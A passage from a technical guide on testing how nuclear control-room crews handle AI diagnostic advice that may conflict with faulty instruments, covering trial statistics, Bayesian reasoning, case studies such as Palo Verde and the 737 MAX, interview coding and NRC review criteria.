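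(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For 12 crews, *p* is 0.22. The same calculation for other numbers of crews, again with nobody following the wrong advice, gives:

| Crews | Highest rate still consistent with the result |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Three operators in one crew don't count as three independent observations, because they hear each other. Repeated runs with the same crew aren't independent either, because the crew learns from each error. A study of 59 crews would need ten plants with six crews each to run the same scenario in the same way.

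Comparisons between groups need even more caution. If 4 of 12 crews follow the wrong advice under one display and none of 12 under another, the second display looks much better. But if the displays were equally good, a difference at least that large would still occur by chance about 9 per cent of the time (by Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples).

A small trial is better at showing that an error can happen than how often it happens. If 1 crew in 12 follows the wrong diagnosis, the true rate might be anywhere from under 1 per cent to 38 per cent, but trained crews clearly can make the error. The replay interview with that crew is then more useful than the percentage. The interviewer may learn that an operator saw all three level channels falling and blamed a single electrical fault. A designer or trainer can act on that, and can write the next scenario to test whether other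 crews reason the same way.

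## Deciding between the AI and the instruments when either may be wrong

A crew can catch wrong AI advice by checking the instruments, provided the instruments are accurate. But transmitters drift, valves stick open while their lights show "closed", and technicians sometimes set alarms too high. When the AI's diagnosis conflicts with a reading, the operator can't assume the reading is right.

### Four combinations

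A pressuriser example can show every combination of right or wrong advice with a right or wrong instrument. The controlling level channel reads low in every row of this table.

| Combination | What is happening | Message | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | A pipe is leaking | "Coolant leak", which agrees with the reading | Follow the leak procedure |
| Only the advice wrong | A pipe is leaking | "Level channel failure", which contradicts the reading | Follow the leak procedure |
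| Only the instrument wrong | The controlling channel is drifting | "Level channel failure", which contradicts the reading | Switch the controller to a healthy channel |
| Both wrong | The controlling channel is drifting | "Coolant leak", which agrees with the reading | Switch the controller to a healthy channel |

An operator who looks only at the level reading and the AI's message can't tell whether both are right or both are wrong, or which one is at fault when they disagree. To choose a response, the operator needs another reading that depends on neither, such as the pressure or the sump level.

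A disagreement between the AI and an instrument shows that something has failed, and most operators would investigate. Nobody has an obvious reason to investigate when the two agree, so the most dangerous case is the one in which both are wrong. A single faulty sensor that feeds both can cause this.

### When the AI and the display share a sensor

In the invented case, the crew gets a low reading, an alarm, a high charging flow and a leak message, and a few minutes later the letdown isolates. All five come from one faulty channel, though they look like separate signs of a leak.

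Bayes' rule shows how far each new piece of evidence should change the operator's mind:

odds of leak to drift afterwards = odds before × (chance of the evidence in a leak ÷ chance of the evidence in a drift)

Suppose that a leak and a sensor drift are equally likely when the alarm comes in, so the odds are 1 to 1. The tool displays "coolant leak" whenever it reads a low level. It reads a low level in both events, so the message appears either way and leaves the odds unchanged. The operator then checks the sump, which reads normal. If the sump reads normal in 5 per cent of leaks and 95 per cent of drifts, the odds of a leak fall to 5 to 95, or 1 to 19.

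A second operator who thinks the tool compares all three level channels would expect the message in 90 per cent of leaks and 10 per cent of drifts.

| | Knows the tool reads one channel | Thinks it compares all three |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of leak to drift at the alarm | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| After "coolant leak" | 1 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| After a normal sump reading | 1 to 19 | 9 to 19 |
| Chance of a leak | 5% | 32% |

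If dismissing a real leak is again ten times as bad as acting on a false one, an operator should drop the leak diagnosis only when a drift is more than ten times as likely as a leak. The first operator should therefore drop it, while the second, who thinks a drift is only about twice as likely, should keep the charging flow up. Both reasoned correctly from the same sump reading, but they act differently because one of them is wrong about the tool's inputs.

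The figures for the sump also depend on when the operator looks. Water from a small leak takes time to collect, so a minute into the event the sump might still read normal in 60 per cent of leaks. The odds of a leak would then be 60 to 95, or a 39 per cent chance. The operator also can't multiply the ratios for readings that tend to go together. A leak too small to raise the sump level may also be too small to trigger the radiation monitors, so two normal readings don't make the odds 1 to 361.

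Trainers and designers can do this arithmetic in advance to work out which reading a crew should check first.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019, killed 346 people. The aircraft had a flight-control function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when it calculated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. MCAS took that angle from one of two sensors on the nose. On both flights the sensor in use gave a false high reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down against the pilots' efforts to raise it.

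In the taxonomy of automation failures, a faulty sensor that feeds the automation is a systemic failure. Skraaning notes that in these crashes the pilots' interaction with the automation then broke down as well.

The sensor fault also set off a stall warning and distorted the airspeed and altitude readings on one side of the cockpit, so the pilots faced several problems that could easily have seemed separate. The second sensor was working, like the other two level channels in the pressuriser case. Boeing had included an alert for disagreement between the two sensors, but because of a software mistake it worked only on aircraft with an optional display.

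The comparison with MCAS is limited because MCAS controlled the aircraft, while an advisory system leaves the controls to the operator. The charging controller is more like MCAS because it also acts on one false reading. The AI adds a plausible explanation of what the controller is doing, which could make a crew slower to intervene.

Boeing later changed MCAS to compare both sensors and stay inactive when they differ too much, because a disagreement between two sensors doesn't show which one is wrong. An advisory system could apply the same rule by displaying "level channels disagree" instead of a diagnosis.

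### Crews whose indications misled them

The studies of misleading indications described here provide evidence on how well crews detect false or missing readings, which were a problem in control rooms long before AI. None of these studies tested AI advice.

Halden researchers based one of their experiments on an event at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona. On 14 March 1993, a tube broke in a steam generator there, and reactor coolant leaked into the steam side. According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 93-56* (1993), the operators suspected a broken tube early on, partly because a radiation alarm on the steam line had come on. They tripped the reactor after about ten minutes, and the alarm cleared. It had detected a short-lived form of nitrogen that the reactor had largely stopped producing. An automatic safety signal had cut off another set of monitors. The last monitor had a very high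 alarm setting and was out of calibration.

The emergency procedure identified a broken tube by radiation alarms. The operators twice reached the step where they check for these alarms, and no alarm was on either time. Two monitors went into alarm about five minutes after the operators had passed the step, but the rules didn't allow them to repeat it. They isolated the steam generator 2 hours and 53 minutes after the tube broke.

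The inspectors found that simulator exercises on this accident always included at least one radiation alarm, so operators had learned to expect one. An AI trained on the same simulator would probably learn to expect one too. It could then make the same mistake as the crew, even if it used none of the same sensors.

At Halden, 14 crews of three licensed operators ran a steam generator tube rupture twice, once with normal indications and once with a simultaneous steam line break and no radiation readings. The NRC report on the experiment counts a crew as failing if it did not identify and isolate the damaged steam generator within a time limit. One crew failed in the simple version and seven in the complex one, although all of them eventually did both. Their main clue was the generator's rising water level.

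In the same runs, a relief valve stayed slightly open after the crew had set it to closed at the end of a pressure reduction. Seven crews saw it marked "open", and all seven shut the backup valve within five minutes. The other seven saw it marked "closed", and none shut the backup valve in that time. The pressure and level in the tank that receives the leaking steam could have exposed the error, but the crews were already moving to the next task in the procedure. Five minutes is a strict limit, and clearer signs of a leak would have appeared later. Even so, the crews were no better at noticing the false "closed" indication than the trainees in the other Halden study were at noticing a false green tick.

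In a second accident, the steam generators lost their water supply. The procedure told crews to begin emergency cooling when the reactor pressure became too high or when two of the three steam generators fell below a level of 12 per cent. Two of the three level readings had failed and would never fall that far. Ten crews' runs were usable:

| How the crew dealt with the false levels | Crews | Start of emergency cooling |
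|---|---|---|
| An operator worked out that the readings were wrong and persuaded the supervisor | 1 | Before the steam generators ran dry |
| The crew unintentionally raised the pressure, which met the other condition | 2 | Before they ran dry |
| The crew suspected the readings but kept trying to restore the water supply | 2 | 4 and 7 minutes after |
| The crew read current values without displaying trends | 3 | 6, 9 and 17 minutes after |
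| The crew displayed the trends but didn't react to them | 2 | 15 and 24 minutes after |

All ten crews started the cooling in time when the readings were correct. In the harder version, the late crews all acted within the 25 minutes the researchers allowed before core damage. Two of the three crews that succeeded did so by accident, so a count of successes would overstate how many understood the plant. The two crews that displayed the trends did worse than most of those that didn't, so an analyst can't assume from an opened trend in a log that the operator checked anything. In one of the crews that suspected the readings, the operators thought the levels were wrong and the supervisor disagreed. An AI message based on the false levels would have given that supervisor another argument for trusting them.

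The crews all came from one Swedish plant and worked with fewer people than usual on an unfamiliar simulator. In the second accident they also had a difficult task competing for their attention, and the researchers couldn't separate its effect from that of the false readings.

In a smaller Halden study, described in the NRC's *Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions* (2025), two crews each went through five accident scenarios, four of them with missing or incorrect indications. They detected the problem in most scenarios. Typically, somebody pointed out a suspect reading to the whole crew, who then checked it against others. In some cases a crew operated something, such as a valve, and noticed that the reading didn't change. The failures still delayed them and led them into wrong procedures. The operators trusted the displays less after incorrect readings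 than after missing ones. Two crews are too few to show how often any of this happens.

### When the procedure doesn't fit

The procedure can't always settle a conflict between the AI and the instruments, because it may rely on the same instrument readings. In the feedwater accident, software that checked whether the cooling condition held would have displayed "not met" for as long as the level readings were false.

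Massaiu (2016), in *Operators' Autonomous Decisions During Emergencies*, reports that 9 of the 14 crews in the complex tube rupture departed from the procedure's prescribed route to reach the right recovery procedure. Most crews that did so succeeded, while most that followed the text exactly ran out of time. Five American crews from three plants showed a similar pattern in other accidents. In one accident, the two crews that followed the procedures most strictly spent 118 and 137 minutes cooling the reactor with emergency injection, compared with 57 to 96 minutes for the others.

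The researchers designed those scenarios so that literal compliance would cause trouble, which makes part of the result unsurprising. Massaiu replies that the strict crews also managed the emergencies worse in ways the design didn't require. In a third study, of six Swedish crews, about 60 per cent of the decisions that went beyond the procedure had positive consequences, which is better than chance but doesn't justify improvising. Massaiu attributes the bad decisions to gaps in engineering knowledge and unfamiliarity with how the plant responds in unusual accidents.

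Crews working with AI advice may need explicit permission to go back to a diagnostic step when new evidence arrives. A plant that tells its operators to verify the AI's advice with the procedure should first find out which sensors the procedure relies on.

### Falsified displays and cyber warnings

Studies that deliberately falsify displays come closest in the literature to staging a conflict between sources. *Investigating Cyber Threats in a Nuclear Power Plant* (Adams, Murchison and Bruneau, 2019) describes a pilot study at Idaho National Laboratory on cyber-attacks, in which two operators spent three days on simulator runs. They faced two faults, a coolant leak into another system and a relief valve stuck open. Each fault appeared once with true indications and twice with indications falsified to look normal, with other malfunctions mixed in to hide the pattern.

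Adams and colleagues expected the falsified runs to reduce safety, raise workload and lower the operators' ratings of their own performance. None of this happened to a significant degree. The core always had enough cooling, partly because automatic safety systems acted. But the study had only one crew, and the runs with true indications came first, when the operators were still having trouble finding the right panels. The operators also switched from trying to diagnose each event on the first day to simply following the procedures afterwards, as they said they would in a plant.

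After the runs, the researchers interviewed the two operators together using a modified version of applied cognitive task analysis, without revealing the falsification. The operators went through the main events and cues of each scenario. For a few scenarios they mentioned that something was wrong with the indicators, and once they joked that it "could be a cyber-attack". The interview revealed suspicions that the workload ratings had missed. This makes the study the best precedent for using the method on false indications, although nobody has used the method to study AI advice that conflicts with such indications.

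Halden ran similar studies with an added warning. *Humans in incident response* (Nystad, 2020) describes a pilot in which a simulated attack froze the pressure readings while the real pressure rose. The operator knew how the reactor normally behaves and noticed that something was wrong, but didn't suspect an attack. After being told that there might be one, the operator began to doubt other information as well.

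The later experiment tested eight operators, one at a time, in four scenarios whose faults could have been technical or malicious, such as a pump that wouldn't start. All eight received a warning about possible cyber incidents before their last two runs. Nystad (2023), in *The operator's role in cybersecurity*, found no significant differences in workload, understanding of the situation or confidence between runs with and without the warning. With eight people, the experiment could have detected only a large difference. Three operators raised security concerns a total of four times, all after the warning. Practice could have contributed, because the warning always came before the later runs, but the warning is the more likely explanation.

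A general warning such as "The AI can make mistakes" seems to make some operators suspicious without telling them what to suspect. A specific warning such as "The leak message uses the controlling level channel" is more useful because it tells the operator which readings can be wrong together and which can serve as a check.

### Staging the conflict

The procedure here and the interview questions based on it are adapted from these studies, and nobody has tested them. The analyst can produce all four combinations on a simulator by running two faults, a real leak and a drifting channel, each with the message "coolant leak" and with the message "level channel failure". Some crews should face both faults without the tool.

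A plant with few crews should probably keep the real leak and the drifting channel, both with the message "coolant leak". The two look the same at first to a crew that reads only the controlling channel, so the analyst can see whether anyone looks for a reading that tells them apart. Half of the crews should get the leak first, to avoid the problem Adams and colleagues had with the order of their runs.

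The simulation must carry the sensor fault through to everything that depends on that sensor and keep everything else correct. It also needs a script for evidence from outside the control room. In the large Halden study, an expert in a gallery answered the crew's phone calls as field operators and managers. The Idaho operators had no such person and asked for one. For the pressuriser, the script should cover the sump, a local inspection of the piping and a technician's report on the level transmitter. Researchers can then tell from the list of calls which independent evidence each crew looked for.

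The analyst can also pause a run to question the crew, but a badly chosen question can reveal the fault. "Do you trust the level reading?" would probably have the same effect as the cyber warning had on the Halden operator. It is safer to blank the screens and have each operator answer "What is the plant doing?" and "Which readings are you basing that on?" on paper.

In the pressuriser timeline, a pause at five minutes, two minutes after the message, gives the crew time to check something first and still leaves time to recover. One pause per run is enough. Half the crews should have no pause and can answer the same questions in the replay interview.

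### Questions about which source the operator believed

After the run, the analyst wants to know whether the operator believed the AI or the instruments, why, and what information would have resolved any doubt. When the two agreed, the operator may not have noticed there was a choice, so the analyst needs one version of the questions for agreement and another for disagreement.

| Aim | If the AI and the instrument disagreed | If they agreed |
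|---|---|---|
| Source believed | Which did you go with at first? | What convinced you that the level was falling? |
| Reason | What did you know about it that made you go with it? | Which of those signs counted most, and why? |
| What would have settled it | Which reading would have told you who was right? | Which reading would have changed your mind? |
| Access to it | Could you have got that reading in time? | Did you have any reason to look at it? |
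| Missing signs | What did you expect to see that wasn't there? | What did you expect to see that wasn't there? |
| Testing by action | Did you do anything to see how the reading would respond? | Did any reading fail to respond to something you did? |
| The rest of the crew | Who saw it differently, and what happened to that view? | Did anyone have doubts that they kept to themselves? |
| Shared inputs, asked last | If that channel had failed, what else would have been wrong? | If that channel had failed, what else would have been wrong? |

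The question about missing signs comes from Palo Verde, where the operators were waiting for an alarm that would not come in time. The question about the crew comes from the Halden supervisor who overruled a correct suspicion. The question about shared inputs has to come last because it reveals the flaw. An operator who answers "just the level display" has not connected the channel with the charging flow or the message.

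Adams and colleagues concluded from their pilot that interviewers should avoid questions that call for a diagnosis, because operators usually make one only after the plant is stable. This advice doesn't fit AI tools well, because the AI's message is itself a diagnosis and reaches the crew early. An interviewer can still follow it by asking which procedure the operators chose and why. If the operators say they never considered the cause, the interviewer has learned something about how the AI's message would work in their control room.

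### Signal validation and its errors

Signal validation, which the UNIST module includes, usually compares redundant sensors or uses other measurements to estimate what a sensor should read. It could distinguish a drifting channel from a leak before the AI makes a diagnosis.

A validation display can miss drifting channels and flag healthy ones. Suppose that it flags 90 per cent of drifting channels and 2 per cent of healthy ones. Starting from the same 1 to 1 odds, a flag makes a drift 45 times as likely as a leak, which would settle the pressuriser case at once. Without a flag, the odds are 98 to 10 in favour of a leak. If the crew then finds a normal sump, the chance of a leak is still about 34 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for a crew without the display, so a drift that the display misses is harder to recognise.

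Comparing measurements can also fail. If two of three channels drift together because of a shared power supply or the same calibration mistake, a majority vote rejects the correct one. In the Halden feedwater accident, software that compared the three steam generators could have flagged the only correct level as the odd one out. An estimate from other measurements has a similar weakness if it uses the charging flow, because that flow follows the faulty channel.

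A display that combines many sensors can hide which one has failed. The NRC report cites experiments by Moray and colleagues with a graphic that combined 35 sensor readings into a single shape representing the state of a plant. The graphic generally helped people detect and diagnose faults, but when one sensor failed, the shape became extremely hard to interpret. Separate gauges would have left the other 34 readings usable. The distorted shape at least looked wrong, whereas a leak message from an AI looks the same whether the sensors behind it are good or bad.

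The industry guidance that the NRC report summarises asks designers to mark invalid data and also data whose validity the system can't establish, for instance because there is no second sensor. A validation display for AI advice therefore needs to distinguish "checked and consistent", "checked and faulty" and "not checked", and should not use a blank space for any of them. It should also name the readings it compared, so that an operator who sees "controlling channel consistent with charging flow" has a chance of spotting that the comparison is worthless.

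## Analysing the material and using it in safety reviews

Ten interviews and a dozen simulator runs can produce several hundred pages of transcript and many hours of recordings. Designers and trainers need a few pages of findings, and a safety reviewer needs to trace each finding back to something an operator said or did. The codes and table columns proposed here for AI advice are untested adaptations.

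### Turning a transcript into codes

The analyst begins by *segmenting* the material, or dividing it into passages. In an interview, a passage is usually a stretch in which the operator talks about one thing, whether in half a sentence or over three answers. A simulator recording divides more naturally at events, such as the AI's message appearing or an operator opening a display. The analyst should set all the boundaries before anyone interprets the passages, because two people who have divided the material differently can't compare their interpretations.

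*Coding* means attaching labels to the passages according to written definitions, which the analyst keeps in a codebook. This short codebook uses passages from the invented interview about the pressuriser:

| Code | Apply it when the operator | Passage |
|---|---|---|
| Belief before the advice | Describes what they thought before the message | "Level going down. I hadn't got any further than that." |
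| Shared check | Compares the advice with a reading that depends on the tool's own inputs | The charging flow was high, "and that's what you'd get with a leak" |
| Independent check | Compares the advice with a reading that doesn't | The pressure was steady |
| Prompted check | Looks because a colleague or procedure asked | The supervisor wanted the pressure |
| Belief about the tool | Describes what the tool reads or when it fails | It probably uses all three level channels |
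| Imagined action | Describes what they would have done | "I'd have gone to the other channels first. Probably." |

A passage can have several codes. The look at the pressure was both independent and prompted, and an analyst who recorded only "independent check" would make the operator seem more sceptical than they were. The "imagined action" code keeps guesses out of the count of things operators did. To apply "shared check", the analyst needs the list of the tool's inputs used to test operators' knowledge.

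### Agreement between analysts

If only one person codes the transcripts, nobody can tell whether the codes depend on the definitions or on that person's opinions. The usual remedy is for two analysts to code the same passages without consulting each other. Suppose that they have 100 passages and are deciding whether "shared check" applies to each:

| | B applies the code | B doesn't |
|---|---|---|
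| **A applies the code** | 40 | 10 |
| **A doesn't** | 5 | 45 |

They agree on 85 passages, so the observed agreement is 0.85. But two people who labelled passages at random would also agree on some of them. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Analyst A applies the code to 50 of 100 passages and analyst B to 45. If they did so at random, both would apply it to 0.50 × 0.45 = 0.225 of the passages, and neither would apply it to 0.50 × 0.55 = 0.275, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.50. The observed agreement is 0.85, which gives a kappa of (0.85 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.70. A kappa of 0 means that the analysts agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means that they agree on everything. Many researchers would accept 0.70, although any cut-off is a convention.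 With 100 passages, the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 0.56 to 0.84.

Percentage agreement can be misleading for rare codes. Suppose two analysts code 100 passages. Both apply the code "doubted the tool" to the same 2 passages, and each applies it alone to 3 others. They agree on 94 passages, but chance agreement is 0.905, so kappa is only 0.37. Most of their agreement comes from the 92 passages to which neither applied the code. Of the 8 passages to which at least one of them applied it, they agree on only 2. Analysts should report both percentage agreement and kappa for each code, because an average over all the codes would hide poor agreement on the rare ones.

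The 15 disagreements over "shared check" can show where the code's definition is unclear. Analyst A may have applied the code whenever an operator mentioned the charging flow, and analyst B only when the operator treated the flow as confirmation. They can then clarify the definition and code a new batch of passages. The kappa to report is the one calculated before they discuss that batch, since agreement after discussion may only mean that one analyst gave way.

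A high kappa shows that two people can apply the definitions in the same way, but it doesn't show that the definitions are right. Two analysts who both mistake the charging flow for independent evidence will miscode every such passage in the same way. They can also agree perfectly about an operator's mistaken memory. A high kappa also isn't evidence that a habit is common among operators, because the 100 passages may come from only five people.

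### The decision requirements table

A *decision requirements table* has a row for each difficult decision, like the one for the drifting-channel exercise. The version here keeps the usual columns for cues and errors, and adds columns for the AI's contribution and for a check that doesn't depend on it. One row for the pressuriser case might look like this:

| Decision | Cues | AI's contribution | Independent check | Likely error |
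|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the circuit losing water, or has the controlling level channel failed? | Controlling channel falling, other two steady or rising; charging flow high; pressure steady | "Coolant leak", based on the controlling channel and the charging flow | Pressure and the other two level channels; later, the sump | Taking the high charging flow as proof of a leak and keeping it high |

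The column for the AI's contribution has to include the tool's inputs as well as its message, because the analyst needs the inputs to fill in the next column, the independent check. The crew also has to be able to make that check in time, so the sump level, which changes slowly, comes last.

The codes supply the evidence for each cell. Suppose seven of ten operators mentioned the charging flow as confirmation, and three looked at the pressure, two of them because a procedure required it. The analyst can write "7 of 10" beside the likely error and "1 of 10 unprompted" beside the check. The analyst should also note when a cell rests on a single interview or only on the vendor's documents.

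As in the interviews and trials, the advice should be right in some of the cases. In a real leak, the likely error may be that operators dismiss the message because the same message was false last month.

Tables are a common choice for presenting results. *The use of cognitive task analysis in clinical and health services research* (Swaby, Shu and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 80 studies of doctors and other clinicians, and found that 66 used tables, graphs or illustrations and 30 used models such as flowcharts. A table shows the order of events poorly, so the analyst should keep the timeline of each event alongside it.

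### Raising confidence in the findings

Roth and colleagues suggest several ways to make conclusions from a small set of interviews and observations more robust. The sample should include people with different levels of experience and in different positions, from several shifts and, if possible, several plants. The analysis should cover the side tasks and distractions that compete with the main task. The team should include engineers who know the design, as well as people who know the methods and people who know the work.

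Swaby and colleagues advise using more than one method, which matters because experts leave things out. They cite evidence that people who describe a procedure from memory may omit up to 70 per cent of the steps and decisions needed to carry it out. Yet only 42 of the 80 studies they reviewed combined several sources of data.

Analysts commonly take their results back to the people they interviewed, and Roth and colleagues recommend asking about both the raw observations and the conclusions. This check is weak for the column on the AI's contribution. If nine in ten operators wrongly believe that the tool reads all three level channels, they will "correct" an entry that was right. Roth and colleagues note that a model of the plant's goals, functions and equipment helps guard against operators' mistaken ideas about how systems work. For AI advice, that model should also cover the tool and show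 which sensors feed which message, and the tool's developer should check it.

Roth and colleagues' final test is whether changes based on the analysis improve performance. They describe a study by Klinger and Klein of a US nuclear plant whose emergency response the NRC had found weak. The plant had considered adding staff and new technology. The analysts interviewed and observed the support team and recommended clearer roles instead. Emergency performance improved, while staff numbers and workload fell. The plant might have improved anyway after the NRC's criticism, but this is still better evidence than agreement among analysts.

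### From the table to displays, training and validation

Such analyses have mainly been used to design displays. Roth and colleagues summarise a review of design work based on cognitive work analysis in which 53 applications concerned displays and only 5 concerned procedures and training.

Goal-directed task analysis already led to a request that the display show which level channel the tool reads. The pressuriser row of the table supports a further request, to show the pressure and the other two level channels beside the leak message. It may be better to have the tool compare all three channels, but designers can consider this only if the table lists the tool's inputs.

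There is some evidence that displays based on this kind of analysis help. In an experiment on the Halden simulator, operators used displays built from an analysis of the plant's functions and physical constraints. In events that no procedure covered, they performed better while detecting the problem than with conventional displays. The experiment didn't involve AI advice.

New displays can also remove something operators relied on. Designers once replaced panels of alarm tiles with scrolling lists of messages, and the lists failed because operators had been judging the state of the whole plant by scanning the tiles. An AI screen that replaces the level trends could cause a similar problem. An analyst who has coded where operators look will know which displays to protect.

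Trainers can use the row almost as a lesson plan. The trainee sees the leak message and the high charging flow, and has to name a reading that would distinguish a leak from a failed channel. Some operators may need more of this practice than others. In *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, Watkins, Grasso and colleagues found in simulator studies that people's general trust in automation, measured beforehand, predicted how they used and rated it. They suggest that people who expect automation to be perfect could get training aimed at that expectation.

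Before a new control room design goes into use, crews demonstrate on a simulator that they can operate the plant with it, a step called *integrated system validation*. Roth and colleagues propose using cognitive task analysis to choose the events, write the questions about what crews are aware of, and structure the debriefings. The table row supplies one such event, a drifting channel with a leak message, and the replay interview can serve as the debriefing. But if all the events come from the table, the validation will test only the errors that the analysts already know about, so at least one should come from somebody else, such as an instructor who has never seen the table.

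### What a safety reviewer could ask for

NRC reviewers use *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2012) to judge how a plant's designers have taken account of human performance. The model has 12 elements. Roth and colleagues propose new criteria for two of them, the review of operating experience and the task analysis. These criteria address the four limitations of ordinary task analysis. None is specific to AI advice, but the last column of this table applies some of the criteria to AI advice.

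| Element | Proposed criterion | What a plant with an AI adviser could show |
|---|---|---|
| Operating experience | Draw on staff, observation and documents | Interviews, observation sheets, and the tool's log compared with the causes that the plant later established |
| Operating experience | Describe how experienced people do the work | The checks operators made before the tool arrived, and the ones they still make |
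| Operating experience | Identify demanding and challenging situations | Events in which the tool and the display share a faulty sensor |
| Task analysis | Include supervisory tasks, such as monitoring automation | Rows for judging the advice and for deciding when to stop checking it |
| Task analysis | Link each task to the plant function it supports | The diagnosis of a falling level, linked to keeping enough water in the circuit |
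| Task analysis | Identify likely errors, what contributes to them and their effect on plant functions | Following wrong advice and rejecting right advice |
| Task analysis | Have somebody independent verify the results | A check of the table by operations staff and by the tool's developer |

Roth and colleagues distinguish *demanding* situations from *challenging* ones. In a demanding situation, the crew knows what to do, but noise, workload or missing equipment makes it hard to do. A challenging situation is hard to detect, understand, decide about or control, for instance because the indications are misleading or suggest a different event. A leak message that agrees with a faulty level channel creates a challenging situation, even if the control room is quiet and the crew has plenty of time.

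In one of their examples, operators at a plant told researchers that the "DG TRIP" alarm for the emergency diesel generator could mislead them. Any of 17 signals set off the alarm, but in an emergency only 3 of them stopped the generator, so the other 14 produced an alarm for a trip that hadn't happened. An AI tool that used this alarm as an input would receive the same false report, so an interview about old equipment can reveal a limit of a new tool.

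These criteria are proposals. The NRC issued the report in April 2022 (NRC, *Research Information Letters*) as a research information letter. The report's disclaimer says that such letters aren't regulatory guidance, although NRC offices may consider them when deciding whether to act. Roth and colleagues left wider peer review and integrating the criteria into the review model for later. As of January 2026, *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues, 2026) still referred reviewers to the 2012 version of the model, which suggests that the NRC had not adopted the criteria.

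A plant therefore can't fail a review for leaving out cognitive task analysis, and Roth and colleagues don't want it to be compulsory. The NRC reviews what an analysis covers and leaves the choice of method to the applicant. Morrow and Hughes Green report that Part 53, the licensing rule for advanced reactors that the NRC finalised in 2026, does require designs to reflect "state-of-the-art human factors principles". Reviewers can look more closely at designs that are novel or depend more on people. An AI adviser for diagnosing accidents would seem to do both, and a decision requirements table would be reasonable to show them. Chemical plants and grid operators outside the NRC's authority can still use the criteria as a checklist.

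### GAINE and the language model behind the advice

Roth and colleagues start from the operator's work, whereas Boring, Spielman and colleagues (2026) at Idaho National Laboratory start from the software. Their *Generative Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation (GAINE)* offers a framework for choosing how to evaluate language models for nuclear use. It divides a model's life into four phases, which are data, development, deployment and monitoring. In each phase, the evaluator can ask whether the developers built the model correctly (verification), whether it does its job (validation) and how it compares with other models or earlier versions (benchmarking). Each of the resulting 12 combinations has an automated evaluation and a human one.

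Boring and colleagues think that no amount of evaluation can make up for a poorly understood workflow, and they recommend task analysis before anyone builds the model. But their framework, GAINE, does not include it. An earlier version, for evaluating control rooms, had a separate row for knowledge elicitation (drawing out what users know), which included task analysis and operators' feedback. GAINE replaces that row with benchmarking. Boring and colleagues say that they should bring parts of knowledge elicitation back in future work.

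In many of GAINE's human evaluations, experts judge whether the model's data or answers are correct and complete. An expert reviewing written answers at a desk has time and knows that the job is to find errors. An operator has neither advantage, so a model can pass this kind of review even if crews would follow its wrong answers. Boring and colleagues found a similar gap when they evaluated small language models that search and summarise NRC documents, as good automated scores didn't guarantee that people could use or trust the results.

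The two approaches overlap at a few points, such as user workflow testing at deployment and periodic audits of users' workflow afterwards. GAINE names only broad types of evaluation at those points and leaves the specific tests for future guidance. The decision requirements table could help define some of these tests. In a workflow test, for example, the evaluator could have operators ask the model about the drifting channel, then score both whether the answer is right and whether the operators find the independent check.

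### When a model update should reopen the analysis

When a well-established model is slightly refined, Boring and colleagues think a limited set of evaluations may be enough to ensure that it hasn't got worse. That is sensible for checking the model, but an update that developers consider minor can greatly affect operators. If a changed threshold makes the leak message appear two minutes earlier, accuracy may stay the same while crews get the diagnosis before they have looked at anything.

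The analyst can prepare for updates by keeping the cases from the prediction tests and the simulator runs. After each update, someone runs the stored cases through the new version and compares the messages and their timing with the old ones. This is a suggested scale for what to do next:

| What has changed | What to redo |
|---|---|
| Nothing in the inputs, messages or timing | Record the comparison and leave the table alone |
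| The message or its timing in some cases | The rows that rest on those cases, and a briefing for operators |
| The instruments that the tool reads | The independent check in every row, and the tests of what operators know |
| The wording, the layout or the confidence figures | Short interviews and at least one simulator run |
| The language model, replaced by a newer version | Every stored question, asked several times because answers vary |
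| The plant or its procedures, with the same tool | The rows for the affected equipment, with new stored cases |

Improving the tool can also make it necessary to repeat part of the analysis. Suppose an update cuts the tool's errors from 20 in 400 messages to 4 in 400. Operators who learned to ignore leak messages after a valve changeover may keep ignoring them once they have become reliable. New operators, who see far fewer wrong messages, may never learn to check. The stored cases would show only that the tool had improved, so the plant also needs to repeat some observation a few months later.

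### Using AI to interview operators and code the answers

Language models can now transcribe an interview, suggest follow-up questions, code the passages or conduct the whole interview. This is attractive because a traditional analysis takes a lot of skilled time. Johnson (2025), in *Cognitive Task Analysis in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 15 studies and concluded that AI works best as an assistant to a human analyst. AI support had an average effect of 0.55 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.20 to 0.90), but the effect was −0.3 when the AI did the eliciting alone.

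These figures are weak evidence. Johnson names nine studies in discussing the effect sizes, but only one is in the reference list, so a reader can't check the rest. The negative figure seems to rest on two studies. Four of the nine compared ordinary cognitive task analysis with no analysis, and had effects between 0.5 and 0.9. If the 0.55 average includes these four, it partly measures the value of interviewing experts, with or without AI. Two researchers assessed each article and settled their differences by discussion, but the review doesn't report kappa or any other measure of how often they agreed beforehand.

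The one traceable study is *Investigating Knowledge Elicitation Automation with Large Language Models*, by van den Bent, Pernisch and Schlobach. According to Johnson, its AI interviews took 10 minutes, compared with 35 for human ones. The formal lists of concepts built from the AI interviews lacked about 20 to 30 per cent of the concepts in the lists from human interviews. The expert had never mentioned between 19 and 32 per cent of the AI-generated content. The study used ChatGPT v4, which is several generations old. A current model would probably miss less and invent less, but the figures still show which errors to test for.

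Other results are more favourable. In *LLMREI*, Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang (2025) tested an AI interviewer in 33 simulated interviews about what a piece of software should do. It made about as many errors as human interviewers and collected a large part of the requirements. They expect it to be most useful when there are many people to interview. But the simulated interviews did not test whether an AI can win the trust of operators who may fear losing their licence.

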